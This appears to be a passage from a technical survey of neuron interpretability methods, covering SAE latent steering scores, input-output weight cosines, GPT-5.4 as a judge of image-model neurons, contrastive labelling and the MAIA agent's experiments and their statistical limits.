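Two latents from the 2B model illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, fires on "primary", and forms of "primary" also top the list of tokens it promotes. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school" and wrote "primary" only occasionally. Later layers apparently used the latent as evidence that the current word was "primary" and predicted the next word. The other, in layer 22, promotes forms of "hair" and has an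 input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

The few latents with high input and output scores resemble the neurons that have learned a continuation. One in layer 18 fires on "contact", and most of the tokens it promotes are forms of that word. "Lenses" is further down the list, but the model kept repeating it when Arad and colleagues amplified the latent. Others linked "long" with "term" and "have" with "been". For such latents, the top of the projected list shows what the latent detects, and the word it makes the model produce appears lower down.

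The input score measures only whether a latent fires on the same tokens that it promotes, not whether it fires consistently. A latent that fired only on "trade" and promoted only "war" would have an input score of zero. The low scores in the middle layers therefore don't show that the latents there are unselective. Those latents may respond to phrases or topics that no single token expresses.

### Choosing latents by their output

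Selecting latents by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per latent and counted how often its 20 promoted tokens appeared. The count averaged 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of latents at random brought no improvement. However, the same 20 tokens determine both the output score and the measure of success, which made much of the gain likely.

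AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each text for whether it contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The results for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All SAE latents, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
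| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Best competing method that edits the model's activations with a single direction | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that the paper claims for filtered latents is relative to AxBench's published scores. Relative to the researchers' own unfiltered run, the improvement was 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. The filter also removes concepts whose latents score badly, so the filtered latents were tested on an easier set of concepts than the other methods. Even so, top-activating texts are evidently a poor basis for choosing a latent to steer with.

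All of these results come from latents in the hidden state and may not carry over to neurons. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the hidden state it reads, so a latent's input and output directions both relate to one representation. An MLP neuron adds to the hidden state, and its output weights need not resemble its input weights.

### Comparing a neuron's input and output weights

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, directly compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 language models. Both sets of weights have one entry per coordinate of the hidden state, so the cosine of the angle between them shows whether a neuron writes in the direction it reads. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Gerstner and Schütze counted a cosine as clearly different from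 zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

Suppose a neuron detects a hidden state in which the model is likely to predict "review". If the cosine between the neuron's input and output weights is near 1, the neuron makes that prediction more likely, and Gerstner and Schütze call it an enrichment neuron. If the cosine is near −1, the neuron makes the prediction less likely and is called a depletion neuron. If the cosine is near 0, the neuron writes something else. Gated neurons have two sets of input weights, which allow for conditional versions. For example, a neuron might make "review" more likely only if the model is also likely to predict a verb.

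In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative at the end. As with GPT-2's suppression neurons, someone who reads only the tokens that a depletion neuron promotes could wrongly conclude that its input and output are unrelated.

Intermediate cosines could come from neurons that turn one concept into a related one. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. Such a neuron would be selective in both its input and its output, even though the two concepts differ.

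The cosine between a neuron's input and output weights doesn't measure selectivity. If both sets of weights are the same equal mixture of "review" and "violin", the cosine is 1 even though the neuron detects and enriches two unrelated concepts.

### Following a latent from its input to its output

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) traces the inputs and outputs of transcoder latents on actual texts. Transcoders resemble SAEs but are trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder latent reads the layer's input and writes part of its output, so it is a closer counterpart to a neuron than an SAE latent is. The paper's method, CircuitLens, identifies the earlier words that made a latent fire, including those that acted through attention. It then has the model generate 15 more tokens and estimates how much the latent contributed to each one.

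One latent in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs. In one example, the model continued the phrase "shall be conducted on" with "the basis of the results". In another, the text stated that a mechanism "is proposed", and the model's next sentence stated that the mechanism "is based on" something. The activating tokens have little in common as words, so a list of them would suggest that the latent is polysemantic. Its outputs are much more consistent, because both continuations describe what something is based on.

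Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a second method, WeightLens, to look for latents that fire on particular tokens whatever the context. They found such tokens for 58.8% of the latents in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In layer 21 of Gemma, many of these latents link words that often occur together, as in "apologize for". The latents without such tokens depend more on context, and descriptions based on top examples also described them poorly.

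The output side was harder to verify. Amplifying a single transcoder latent rarely had a large effect on the text, and scores for this effect were low in every layer and for every kind of description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since other parts of the model can produce much of the same effect. A latent's output can be selective even if changing that one latent makes little difference.

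### Four combinations

A unit can be selective in what it detects, in what it writes, in both or in neither. The examples so far fit all four combinations, as far as their strongest activations show:

| | Writes one concept | Writes several concepts, or none that the vocabulary expresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Detects one kind of input** | The unit that links business rivalry with "war" | Early GPT-2 neurons that fire on one word and mainly inform later layers |
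| **Detects several kinds of input** | The latent that fires on "on" and certain verbs and leads to "based on" | The Gemma neuron that fires on signed quantities and on "wasn't until" |

Most proxies measure only a neuron's inputs or only its outputs. Vocabulary kurtosis could distinguish only the two columns, while top-activating examples and the similarity of activating images could distinguish only the two rows. If a neuron has high kurtosis and incoherent top examples, both results may be correct.

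Some units in the right-hand column have a precise effect that isn't about tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) projects each latent onto input and output tokens and also checks its effect on attention. A latent can change what a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it, without matching a recognisable token on either side. Someone who checked only the two token lists could mistake such a latent for one that is selective in neither its inputs nor its outputs.

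Rosetta neurons are matched across models because their activations rise and fall together, so they detect similar things but could still have different effects on the output. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes the same problem for latents, where comparing activation patterns, directions, effects on the output and written descriptions can give different results. Inputs and outputs do seem to be related, since Dravid and colleagues found higher average vocabulary kurtosis among Rosetta neurons than among other neurons. But a difference in averages doesn't show that any particular pair of matched neurons promotes the same tokens.

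## GPT-5.4 as a judge of image-model neurons

Image encoders don't predict words, so researchers can't project a neuron's output weights onto a vocabulary. To study how selectivity changes with the size of an image model, Dravid and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, whether a single visual feature explained each neuron's strongest activations.

### The judging procedure

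Dravid and colleagues found Rosetta neurons in image models by matching each image encoder with a diffusion model, which generates images. They also used the generated images for judging. Each diffusion model produced 50,000 images, about 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

For each neuron, the researchers averaged its activation over all the patches of an image and ranked the images by this average. They put the top 20 in a grid, showing each image beside its activation map and a copy of the image with the map overlaid. GPT-5.4 then gave a yes-or-no judgment on whether one feature or concept explained why the neuron fired in all of the images, and either described the feature or gave its reason for finding none.

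At each model size, GPT-5.4 judged five separate sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons. Each group therefore has 500 neurons, which gives a rate near 50% a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points.

In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the share of Rosetta neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the share of other neurons judged monosemantic fell. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern in DINOv2 and in diffusion models. For Rosetta neurons, these two results are not independent, because each matched pair contributes one neuron to each result. The other neurons were sampled separately, and their rates differed between the two families.

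Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of all neurons as these models grow, so the rate for a whole model would get closer to the falling rate of the other neurons.

The diffusion models changed along with the encoders, so GPT-5.4 received different images at each size. Better images might make any neuron easier to interpret, but that should raise both groups' rates, so it doesn't readily explain why one rose while the other fell.

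Depth is harder to rule out because Dravid and colleagues drew the other neurons at random from each model, so the two groups may come from different layers. In one OpenCLIP model, Rosetta neurons were concentrated in early layers, where simple features such as textures tend to be common. But the depth of Rosetta neurons showed no consistent trend across sizes, so it probably doesn't account for the whole pattern.

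### Averaging over the whole image

Averaging a neuron's activation over patches favours features that cover a large area. Suppose an image has 196 patches, and a neuron has an activation of 10 on the four patches that show a dog's eye and 0 on the rest. Its average is 40/196, or 0.20. An image with an activation of 0.3 on every patch has an average of 0.3 and ranks higher, although its peak is 0.3 rather than 10.

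Slightly negative activations make this worse. If each of the 192 patches without the eye had an activation of −0.1, the first image's average would fall to 0.11.

The top 20 for a neuron that detects a small detail could therefore mostly reflect its weak background activations, and GPT-5.4 might reasonably label the neuron polysemantic. If larger models have more neurons for small details, this could explain part of the falling rate among other neurons.

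Whole-image averages are common in this kind of work, and Chiaburu and colleagues also used them to select images. Bağcı and colleagues instead ranked individual patches to find the concepts behind a neuron's activations. Ranking patches would put the dog's eye first, but one image could appear several times in the list.

The mix of images matters too. With about 50 images per class, a single class could fill the top 20 even if the neuron fired almost as strongly on an unrelated class. GPT-5.4 would then get 20 similar images and no evidence that the neuron also responds to the other class.

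### A prompt that accepts unnamed features

The prompt defines a feature broadly. The objects may differ as long as the neuron responds to the same texture, shape or colour, and abstract concepts and patterns that are hard to name also count. This avoids a weakness of Network Dissection, which can label a unit only with concepts from a fixed list.

GPT-5.4 could answer yes even for an unselective neuron, because almost any 20 photographs have something in common, such as curved edges or an outdoor setting. Dravid and colleagues don't report how often it answered yes for 20 random images or for a random direction in activation space. These rates could be high, since annotators in the BERT experiment found a pattern among the top sentences for 82% of random directions.

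The prompt also doesn't specify how broad a single feature can be. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classes a neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports as monosemantic, and one that responds to doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic. Yet each pair shares a category, air travel for the first and food for the second. The paper acknowledges that the distinction can't always be made. GPT-5.4 has to make it for every neuron, and a different model or a reworded prompt could give a different result.

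However, the prompt requires the feature to explain all 20 images, so a strict judge would reject a neuron because of a single image that doesn't fit.

### More images and fewer "yes" verdicts

Dravid and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 2 and 50 images per neuron. The more images GPT-5.4 saw, the fewer neurons it judged monosemantic. The rates began to level off at around 20 images, so the researchers chose that number.

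A simple model shows why the rate would fall. Suppose that a neuron's main feature appears in each of its top images with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and that the judge says yes only if it appears in all of them:

| Images shown | Chance of "yes" if 99% of images fit | Chance of "yes" if 95% fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
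| 50 | 61% | 8% |

The neurons are the same in every row, but the second neuron's rating changes from almost certainly monosemantic to almost certainly polysemantic. A statement such as "60% of this model's neurons are monosemantic" therefore means little unless we know how many images, which prompt and which judge were used.

Comparing groups is more reliable. Dravid and colleagues found that the gap between Rosetta and other neurons stayed about the same at every number of images. Suppose the rates are 80% for Rosetta neurons and 60% for the others with five images, and 60% and 40% with 20. We can't determine the true share of monosemantic neurons from these rates, but the Rosetta group is 20 points ahead both times. The ratio between the rates still changes from 1.33 to 1.5, so a claim that one group has "1.5 times as many" monosemantic neurons would depend on the number of images.

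The gap grows from 8 points to 53 in the simple model, but Dravid and colleagues found a stable gap, which suggests that GPT-5.4 doesn't work like the strict judge. It may overlook an occasional stray image, or both groups may contain similar shares of borderline neurons whose verdicts change as more images appear.

A stable gap doesn't rule out every bias. Leniency that affects both groups equally cancels out in the difference, but leniency towards textures would skew it if one group had more texture neurons. Dravid and colleagues present the verdicts as evidence of relative trends across large groups of neurons.

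### Predicting ten new images

To check GPT-5.4 as a judge, Dravid and colleagues tested whether it could predict which new images would activate a neuron. They used five sets of 100 random neurons from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest OpenCLIP model they studied. For each neuron, they gave GPT-5.4 the usual 20 images with their activation maps, then asked it to pick which of ten new images, shown without maps, would activate the neuron. Five of the new images were those ranked 21 to 25 by activation, and the other five were random images from the lower half of the neuron's activations.

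| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 50% |
| Precision (share of its picks that were right) | 86.5% | 50% |
| Recall (share of the activating images it picked) | 69.8% | 50% |

On average, GPT-5.4 picked about 3.5 of the five activating images and 0.6 of the five others. It evidently recognises something the strongest images share and can find it in new ones.

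However, the precision depends on the even mix of images. GPT-5.4 wrongly picked about 11% of the images from the lower half. At that rate, it would pick more than 2,500 of the 25,000 images in the lower half of the full dataset, far more than the 25 strongest images used in the experiment.

The test is also easy in that it had no near misses, meaning images that resemble the activating ones but barely activate the neuron, because the positives came from the top 0.05% of the dataset and the negatives from the bottom 50%. If a neuron detects cardboard cartons and its top images all show a cat in a carton, GPT-5.4 might conclude that it detects cats. The next five images would probably show cats in cartons too, and five random images would rarely show a cat, so the wrong answer would score almost perfectly.

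The test also doesn't check the yes-or-no verdict on whether a neuron is monosemantic, because a polysemantic neuron can still be predictable. Most neurons in a random sample would not be Rosetta neurons, and many may be polysemantic, yet GPT-5.4 reached 79.2% accuracy. Comparing accuracy between neurons judged monosemantic and those judged polysemantic would have been more informative. If the verdicts track selectivity, accuracy should be higher for the neurons judged monosemantic.

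### Contrastive labelling

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (April 2026), Bouanani, Berend and colleagues used contrasting images to choose better labels for neurons. For each of a neuron's top images, they used CLIP to search for the most similar image on which the neuron's activation was below its average. If the top images show cats in cartons, the contrasting images might show cats elsewhere, which suggests that the carton matters.

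They used the contrasting images in two ways. One was to show a vision-language model nine top images and nine contrasting ones, and ask for three concepts, each at most four words long, that all the top images share and the contrasting ones lack. They tested this on 200 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP, with six versions of the vision-language model InternVL.

The labels became more varied, with an average of 529 distinct labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model was given only top images. To check the labels against the latents' behaviour, Bouanani and colleagues had another model, SigLIP, estimate how strongly each image matched a label, and correlated this with the latent's activation. The correlation improved significantly for five of the six versions of InternVL, by more than 18% in the best case.

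The other use was in choosing a label from a long list. An existing method, SemanticLens, averages the CLIP vectors of a neuron's top images and picks the label whose text vector is closest. Bouanani and colleagues first remove part of what each top image shares with its contrasting image. If $p$ is the vector of a top image and $c$ that of its contrasting image, both of length 1, the adjusted vector is

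$$p - \gamma \,(p \cdot c)\, c$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much to remove, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything in the direction of $c$. Suppose that "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions, that $p$ is 0.6 carton plus 0.8 cat, and that $c$ is pure cat. Without an adjustment, "cat" wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the cat part shrinks to 0.4 and "carton" wins.

To test the chosen labels, they generated images from each label with a diffusion model and measured how strongly the neuron responded, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images. The table shows the averages for 200 units per model, with $\gamma = 1$ for the contrastive method. The list of candidates contained either ImageNet class names only, or those names plus labels from a vision-language model that saw top images alone or both kinds:

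| Units | Method | Class names only | Plus labels from top images | Plus labels from both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 channels | SemanticLens | 28.2 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-50 channels | Contrastive | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| ResNet-101 channels | SemanticLens | 35.3 | 38.4 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-101 channels | Contrastive | 37.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| Latents, TopK SAE | SemanticLens | 50.4 | 53.1 | 53.6 |
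| Latents, TopK SAE | Contrastive | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| Latents, basic SAE | SemanticLens | 29.0 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Latents, basic SAE | Contrastive | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.3 |

The contrastive method scored 14% higher than SemanticLens on average. Across all the labelling methods in the study, adding labels written from top images raised scores by about 8%, compared with about 10% for labels written from both top and contrasting images. Most of the benefit of the new labels therefore came from having a vision-language model write them. The contrasting images mattered more for choosing between labels than for writing them.

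The contrastive method corrected other methods' labels for one latent. Nearly all its top images contained a spider, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrastive method chose "spider web", which activated the latent more strongly. One of the latent's top five images also showed a web without a spider.

The gains were smaller over the full range of activations, where the contrastive labels had an average correlation of about 0.26 with activation in the best setting. The best competing method, which fits a weighted mixture of concepts to all of a neuron's activations, reached 0.28. Even the better labels leave most of the variation in activation unexplained.

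Removing too much can also make a good label worse. One latent responded to elephants, but its contrasting images showed other animals in similar places. With $\gamma = 1$, the method removed much of the animal content that the images shared and chose "elephant tree", a plant, whereas with $\gamma = 0.5$ it chose "African elephant".

The same problem appeared with skin lesions, where the top and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, removing the whole shared direction leaves a vector 0.28 times as long as the original. The full adjustment did worse than SemanticLens when the eight diagnostic classes were the only labels. The half-strength version did best when the list also included labels from GPT-5.2, which had seen both the top and contrasting images.

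A more accurate label doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic. The prompt requires exactly three concepts, so the model can't answer that the images have nothing in common. A neuron that fires on both cats and violins could still score well with the label "cat", because it could respond strongly to generated images of cats. In a yes-or-no test like that of Dravid and colleagues, contrasting images could expose an incidental feature such as the cat in the carton, but neither paper tests this.

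### Selecting neurons before judging them

A high score can also come from the choice of neurons. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (July 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues trained a small network on top of CLIP's image vectors and reported that its neurons were highly selective. They used CLIP to measure the average similarity among the 20 images that activated each neuron most, then judged only the neurons whose top images were most alike.

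GPT-5.4-mini wrote a caption for each image and a one-sentence explanation of what the captions had in common. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, then checked the explanation against each caption. Across 430 neurons, the explanations fitted 82.9% of the images according to GPT-5.4-mini and 82.4% according to Gemini-3-Flash.

The selection makes a high score likely because images with similar CLIP vectors tend to have similar captions, and one sentence can easily fit most of them. Tang and colleagues compare the result with a threshold of 0.5 from earlier work, but report no score for neurons they didn't select.

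A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons whose scores are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and that image similarity has a correlation of 0.7 with the score. The 20 neurons with the most similar images will then average about 0.75, although the layer's average only just reaches the threshold.

It is also unclear how strict the selection was. Tang and colleagues say they kept 20 neurons per layer, but they trained a three-layer network on each of two datasets, which would give 120 neurons instead of 430.

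GPT-5.4-mini wrote each explanation from the same 20 images that the evaluators then used to test it, so the score doesn't show whether the explanation works on new images. The evaluators also saw no images that failed to activate the neuron, so the test can't establish selectivity. An explanation as vague as "a photograph of an object" could fit every caption and score 1.

The two evaluators agreed on 91.0% of the images. Because both answered yes more than 80% of the time, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.687, which is fairly good. But both evaluators read the same captions, so an error in a caption could mislead both.

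The score is also more lenient than a yes-or-no verdict on all 20 images. At the average score of 82.9%, the explanation doesn't fit three or four of a neuron's top 20 images. Under a strict reading of the prompt that Dravid and colleagues used, such a neuron would count as polysemantic.

### Do people agree with the models?

Dravid and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same neurons as GPT-5.4, and work from 2025 and 2026 seems to lack such direct comparisons. The large user study by Pach and colleagues tested a similarity score instead of a model's judgment. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation involved no people.

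The closest comparison for image models is a small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues. They asked 16 people to do the same task as their language model, which was to describe what an SAE latent responds to and then predict its activation on parts of new images. The people saw the images, while the language model read captions. Across 14 images, the model's prediction scores correlated with the people's at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from weak to strong.

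The survey also covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water. Most participants identified both concepts but found it harder to predict the activations, and the language model outscored the average participant on both latents. The results suggest that people and models find some of the same images difficult, but don't show whether they would agree about which neurons are monosemantic.

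Evidence from text is a little more direct. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains how mixture-of-experts language models choose which few specialised parts of the network process each token. In a blind test of the explanations, two people and a language model labelled the same examples. The model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other. The test was small, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the model is as good as a person. A model that judges text well may still misread images.

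Without human verdicts, vision-language models can still be compared with other automated measures. Bağcı and colleagues ranked 12 sets of units from DINOv2 using three vision-language models as judges, and also used DINOv2's own vectors to score how similar each unit's top images were. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated from their published figures, is 0.76. The clearest exception is principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data. The judges ranked it fifth, but its similarity score was lower than that of the ordinary neurons, which they ranked ninth. The figures don't show which measure is closer to human judgment.

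Human verdicts also contain errors. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether images contained clear concepts such as a lizard, and found an error rate of about 13%. A perfect judge would agree with a single worker only 87% of the time. Two workers who made errors independently would agree 77% of the time, so a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make many mistakes.

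Errors matter most for rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a worker with a 13% error rate will mark about nine of them, along with 129 images that have no lizard. Taking the majority answer of three independent workers for each image lowers the error rate to less than 5%.

Oikarinen and colleagues also criticise studies that show people only a neuron's top images, and GPT-5.4's verdicts have the same limitation. They propose instead estimating the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across the whole dataset. To keep this affordable, they mainly show workers the images that most affect the correlation, and combine the answers in a way that allows for errors. This reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. Researchers could check GPT-5.4's descriptions in the same way, at least for features that people can recognise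 from a short description.

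## MAIA, an agent that experiments on neurons

GPT-5.4 judged neurons from images that researchers had already selected. A model can test its own explanations if it can also make new images and measure how the neuron responds to them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a system, called MAIA, built around GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images.

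### From labels to experiments

MAIA builds on methods that label a neuron in a single pass. MILAN (2022), a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of neurons, describes the image regions that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP to match a neuron's activating images against a list of candidate words and picks the best fit. Neither method alters an image to find out which part made the neuron fire.

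MAIA runs experiments by writing short Python programs. It can retrieve the 15 images in ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most, generate images from a text prompt with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion, and edit images with InstructPix2Pix. For every image, it receives the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with the most activating region highlighted. Because the activation is not averaged over the whole image, a small detail such as a dog's eye can still produce a high value.

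MAIA's instructions are to list several hypotheses, test them, revise the list and repeat until it is confident. If the neuron responds to more than one concept, the final description should name each one, joined by "OR".

### A neuron that responds to bow ties

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA running this loop on one neuron. The images that activated the neuron most showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. From these images alone, the neuron could have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA listed all three as hypotheses, then generated and edited images to test each one. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response.

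The face and chin were in the image both before and after the edit, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. More top images might not have helped, since formal photographs nearly always show a tie and a chin together.

But one edit isn't enough to establish what the neuron detects. The chin might also contribute, or the neuron might respond to a tie only when someone is wearing it. Suppose the activation is 2 for a bare neck and 9 for a neck with a bow tie. If a bow tie on a table also gives 9, the neck doesn't matter. If it gives 2, the neuron responds only to the two together. Rott Shaham and colleagues show a related test, in which MAIA put a bow tie on a pet and on a child to find out whether the response depended on the wearer.

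MAIA also has to think of the right images to test, and a neuron's top 15 images may not show a second feature to which it responds more weakly. MAIA's instructions make this worse, because they are to describe what activates the neuron most and to update hypotheses only when new images produce higher activations than before. MAIA can test causes better than a list of top images can, but it still concentrates on the neuron's highest activations.

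### Synthetic neurons with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons whose selectivity they chose. Each is a small program that takes an image and returns an activation and a highlighted region, as a real neuron does in MAIA's experiments.

A synthetic neuron for stripes is built by giving the word "stripes" to Grounded DINO, a model that draws a box around whatever a text prompt names. A second model, SAM, then traces the outline inside the box. The neuron's activation is Grounded DINO's confidence that stripes are present, and the neuron doesn't fire if that confidence is too low.

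About half of the neurons were monosemantic. Over a quarter were polysemantic and responded to either of two concepts, such as trains or musical instruments. The rest were conditional and responded to one concept only if another was also present, such as a dog only if the image also contained a leash. The concepts came from a collection of 60,000 human descriptions of real neurons.

MAIA, MILAN and human experts then described the neurons without knowing how they had been built. The experts were eight interpretability researchers who had the same tools and instructions as MAIA, and they described a quarter of the neurons. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the true label with two competing descriptions and chose the closer one:

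| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Experts against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against experts | 53% |

MAIA was clearly better than MILAN and about as good as the experts. Workers chose MAIA over the experts 53% of the time, which the paper describes as a slight preference. But with ten workers judging each of about 21 neurons, the usual 95% interval is 46% to 60%, so the data can't support a difference that small.

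This is a rare direct check because the researchers knew the right answer in advance, as in the toy models with known features. Most tests of a neuron description compare one proxy with another, such as a written label with an image-similarity score, and both can be wrong in the same way. The researchers could also include polysemantic neurons on purpose.

The percentages show which description was closer, not how often MAIA was right. A worker choosing between "animals" and "circular objects" for a neuron that detects tails would probably choose "animals", though neither is correct. The scores also combine all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both concepts of a polysemantic neuron. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, warns that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require expert knowledge. This concern matters less here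 because the concepts are everyday things such as hats, boats and pizza.

### Why real neurons may be harder

Every synthetic neuron responds to something that a detector can find from a short name. Rott Shaham and colleagues checked by hand that the detector handled every concept consistently. These requirements excluded neurons for edges and for visual patterns such as the spokes shared by bicycle wheels and some flowers. MAIA also writes its hypotheses in words, so the test covers the kind of selectivity that suits MAIA best.

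Synthetic neurons also respond only to their own concepts, whereas a neuron in a real network may respond faintly to dozens of other features because of superposition. Polysemantic synthetic neurons are simplified too. When an image contains both of a neuron's concepts, the activation is the average of the two confidences. If a train scores 0.8 and an instrument 0.6, an image with both scores 0.7, which is less than the train alone. Under the linear picture of features, the two contributions would add up. An experiment that puts both concepts in one image could therefore mislead MAIA about a synthetic neuron, even though the same experiment could help it with a real one.

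### Results on real neurons

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image models: a ResNet-152 classifier, a version of CLIP, and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. For each description from MAIA, MILAN and the experts, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images, and the researchers pooled these prompts. A second copy of GPT-4 then used each description to pick the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely, and the image generator DALL-E 3 turned the chosen prompts into pictures.

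Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. If MILAN labels a neuron "trains" and MAIA finds that it also responds to dogs, the pool contains dog prompts. GPT-4 would probably count these as unrelated to "trains", but the neuron would fire on them. If every method misses the dogs, the pool has no dog prompts and the test can't expose the omission.

In a separate test, people read a description and tried to pick the set of images that strongly activated the neuron from four sets, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The first two rows of the table give the average activation on the images predicted to activate the neuron, minus the average on the others. The last three show how often people picked the right set:

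| | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| Activation difference, CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |
| Correct choices, ResNet-152 | 66.0% | n/a | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| Correct choices, CLIP | 57.2% | n/a | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| Correct choices, DINO | 48.0% | n/a | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA beat MILAN throughout, but CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, did about as well as MAIA on ResNet-152 and CLIP. MAIA had a large lead over CLIP-Dissect on DINO, though about 94% of that lead came from the 25 neurons in a single layer. The comparison uses raw activations, so a few neurons with a large range can dominate an average.

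People also predicted a neuron's behaviour better from the experts' descriptions than from MAIA's in all three models. The near tie between MAIA and the experts on synthetic neurons therefore doesn't fully carry over to real ones, as one would expect if synthetic neurons are easier.

The clearest evidence that experiments help comes from a test with misleading backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background, such as snow or jungle, and switched the backgrounds in the test images. A neuron that seems to detect a breed might instead detect the snow behind the dog, and the training images that activate it most would look the same either way.

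MAIA examined 50 neurons and selected 22 that it judged to respond to a dog breed regardless of the background. A new classifier that used only these neurons was 83.7% accurate, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and 70.5% for 22 chosen at random. When GPT-4V labelled each neuron's top images and the researchers kept the 23 neurons with dog-related labels, accuracy was 69.0%, no better than random selection. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers asked MAIA whether the background mattered but asked GPT-4V only for a label. However, GPT-4V would have had little basis for judging this from top images alone.

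### MAIA's mistakes

MAIA is prone to confirmation bias. In one case, it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the top dataset images, then stopped experimenting and gave a description that fitted only that scene. A single high activation shows that something in the image activates the neuron, but the image also contains many things that don't affect it. To limit this bias, MAIA can use a new instance of GPT-4V, which isn't given the hypotheses, to describe the images. This reduces the risk of misreading an image, but it doesn't make MAIA run more tests.

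Faulty images are the other main problem. InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. Stable Diffusion had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. If the flag is still there, a high activation could be mistaken for evidence that the neuron responds to bare poles. The researchers prevented some of these errors by telling MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie.

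Better image tools improved MAIA's descriptions. On the CLIP neurons that the experts had also described, the activation difference was 0.44 when MAIA could use only dataset images, 1.87 with images from Stable Diffusion and 2.44 with images from DALL-E 3. Current image generators are far better than those of 2024, so image generation should now limit MAIA less, though editing an image can still change more than the feature being tested.

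### Later agents and audits

Later systems are designed to make the checks that MAIA sometimes skipped. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which looks for the visual attributes that a model relies on. After reaching a conclusion, SAIA predicts which new images will score high and which will score low. If the model's responses don't match, SAIA runs another round of experiments, up to ten. If no conclusion has passed by then, it returns the one that best matched the model's behaviour. This check would probably have caught the underwater mistake, as long as some of the new images weren't underwater.

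*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) extends the approach to language models with InterpAgent, which uses one agent to search for features and another to explain them. A user can therefore ask for features selective for Spanish text without knowing where in the model to look.

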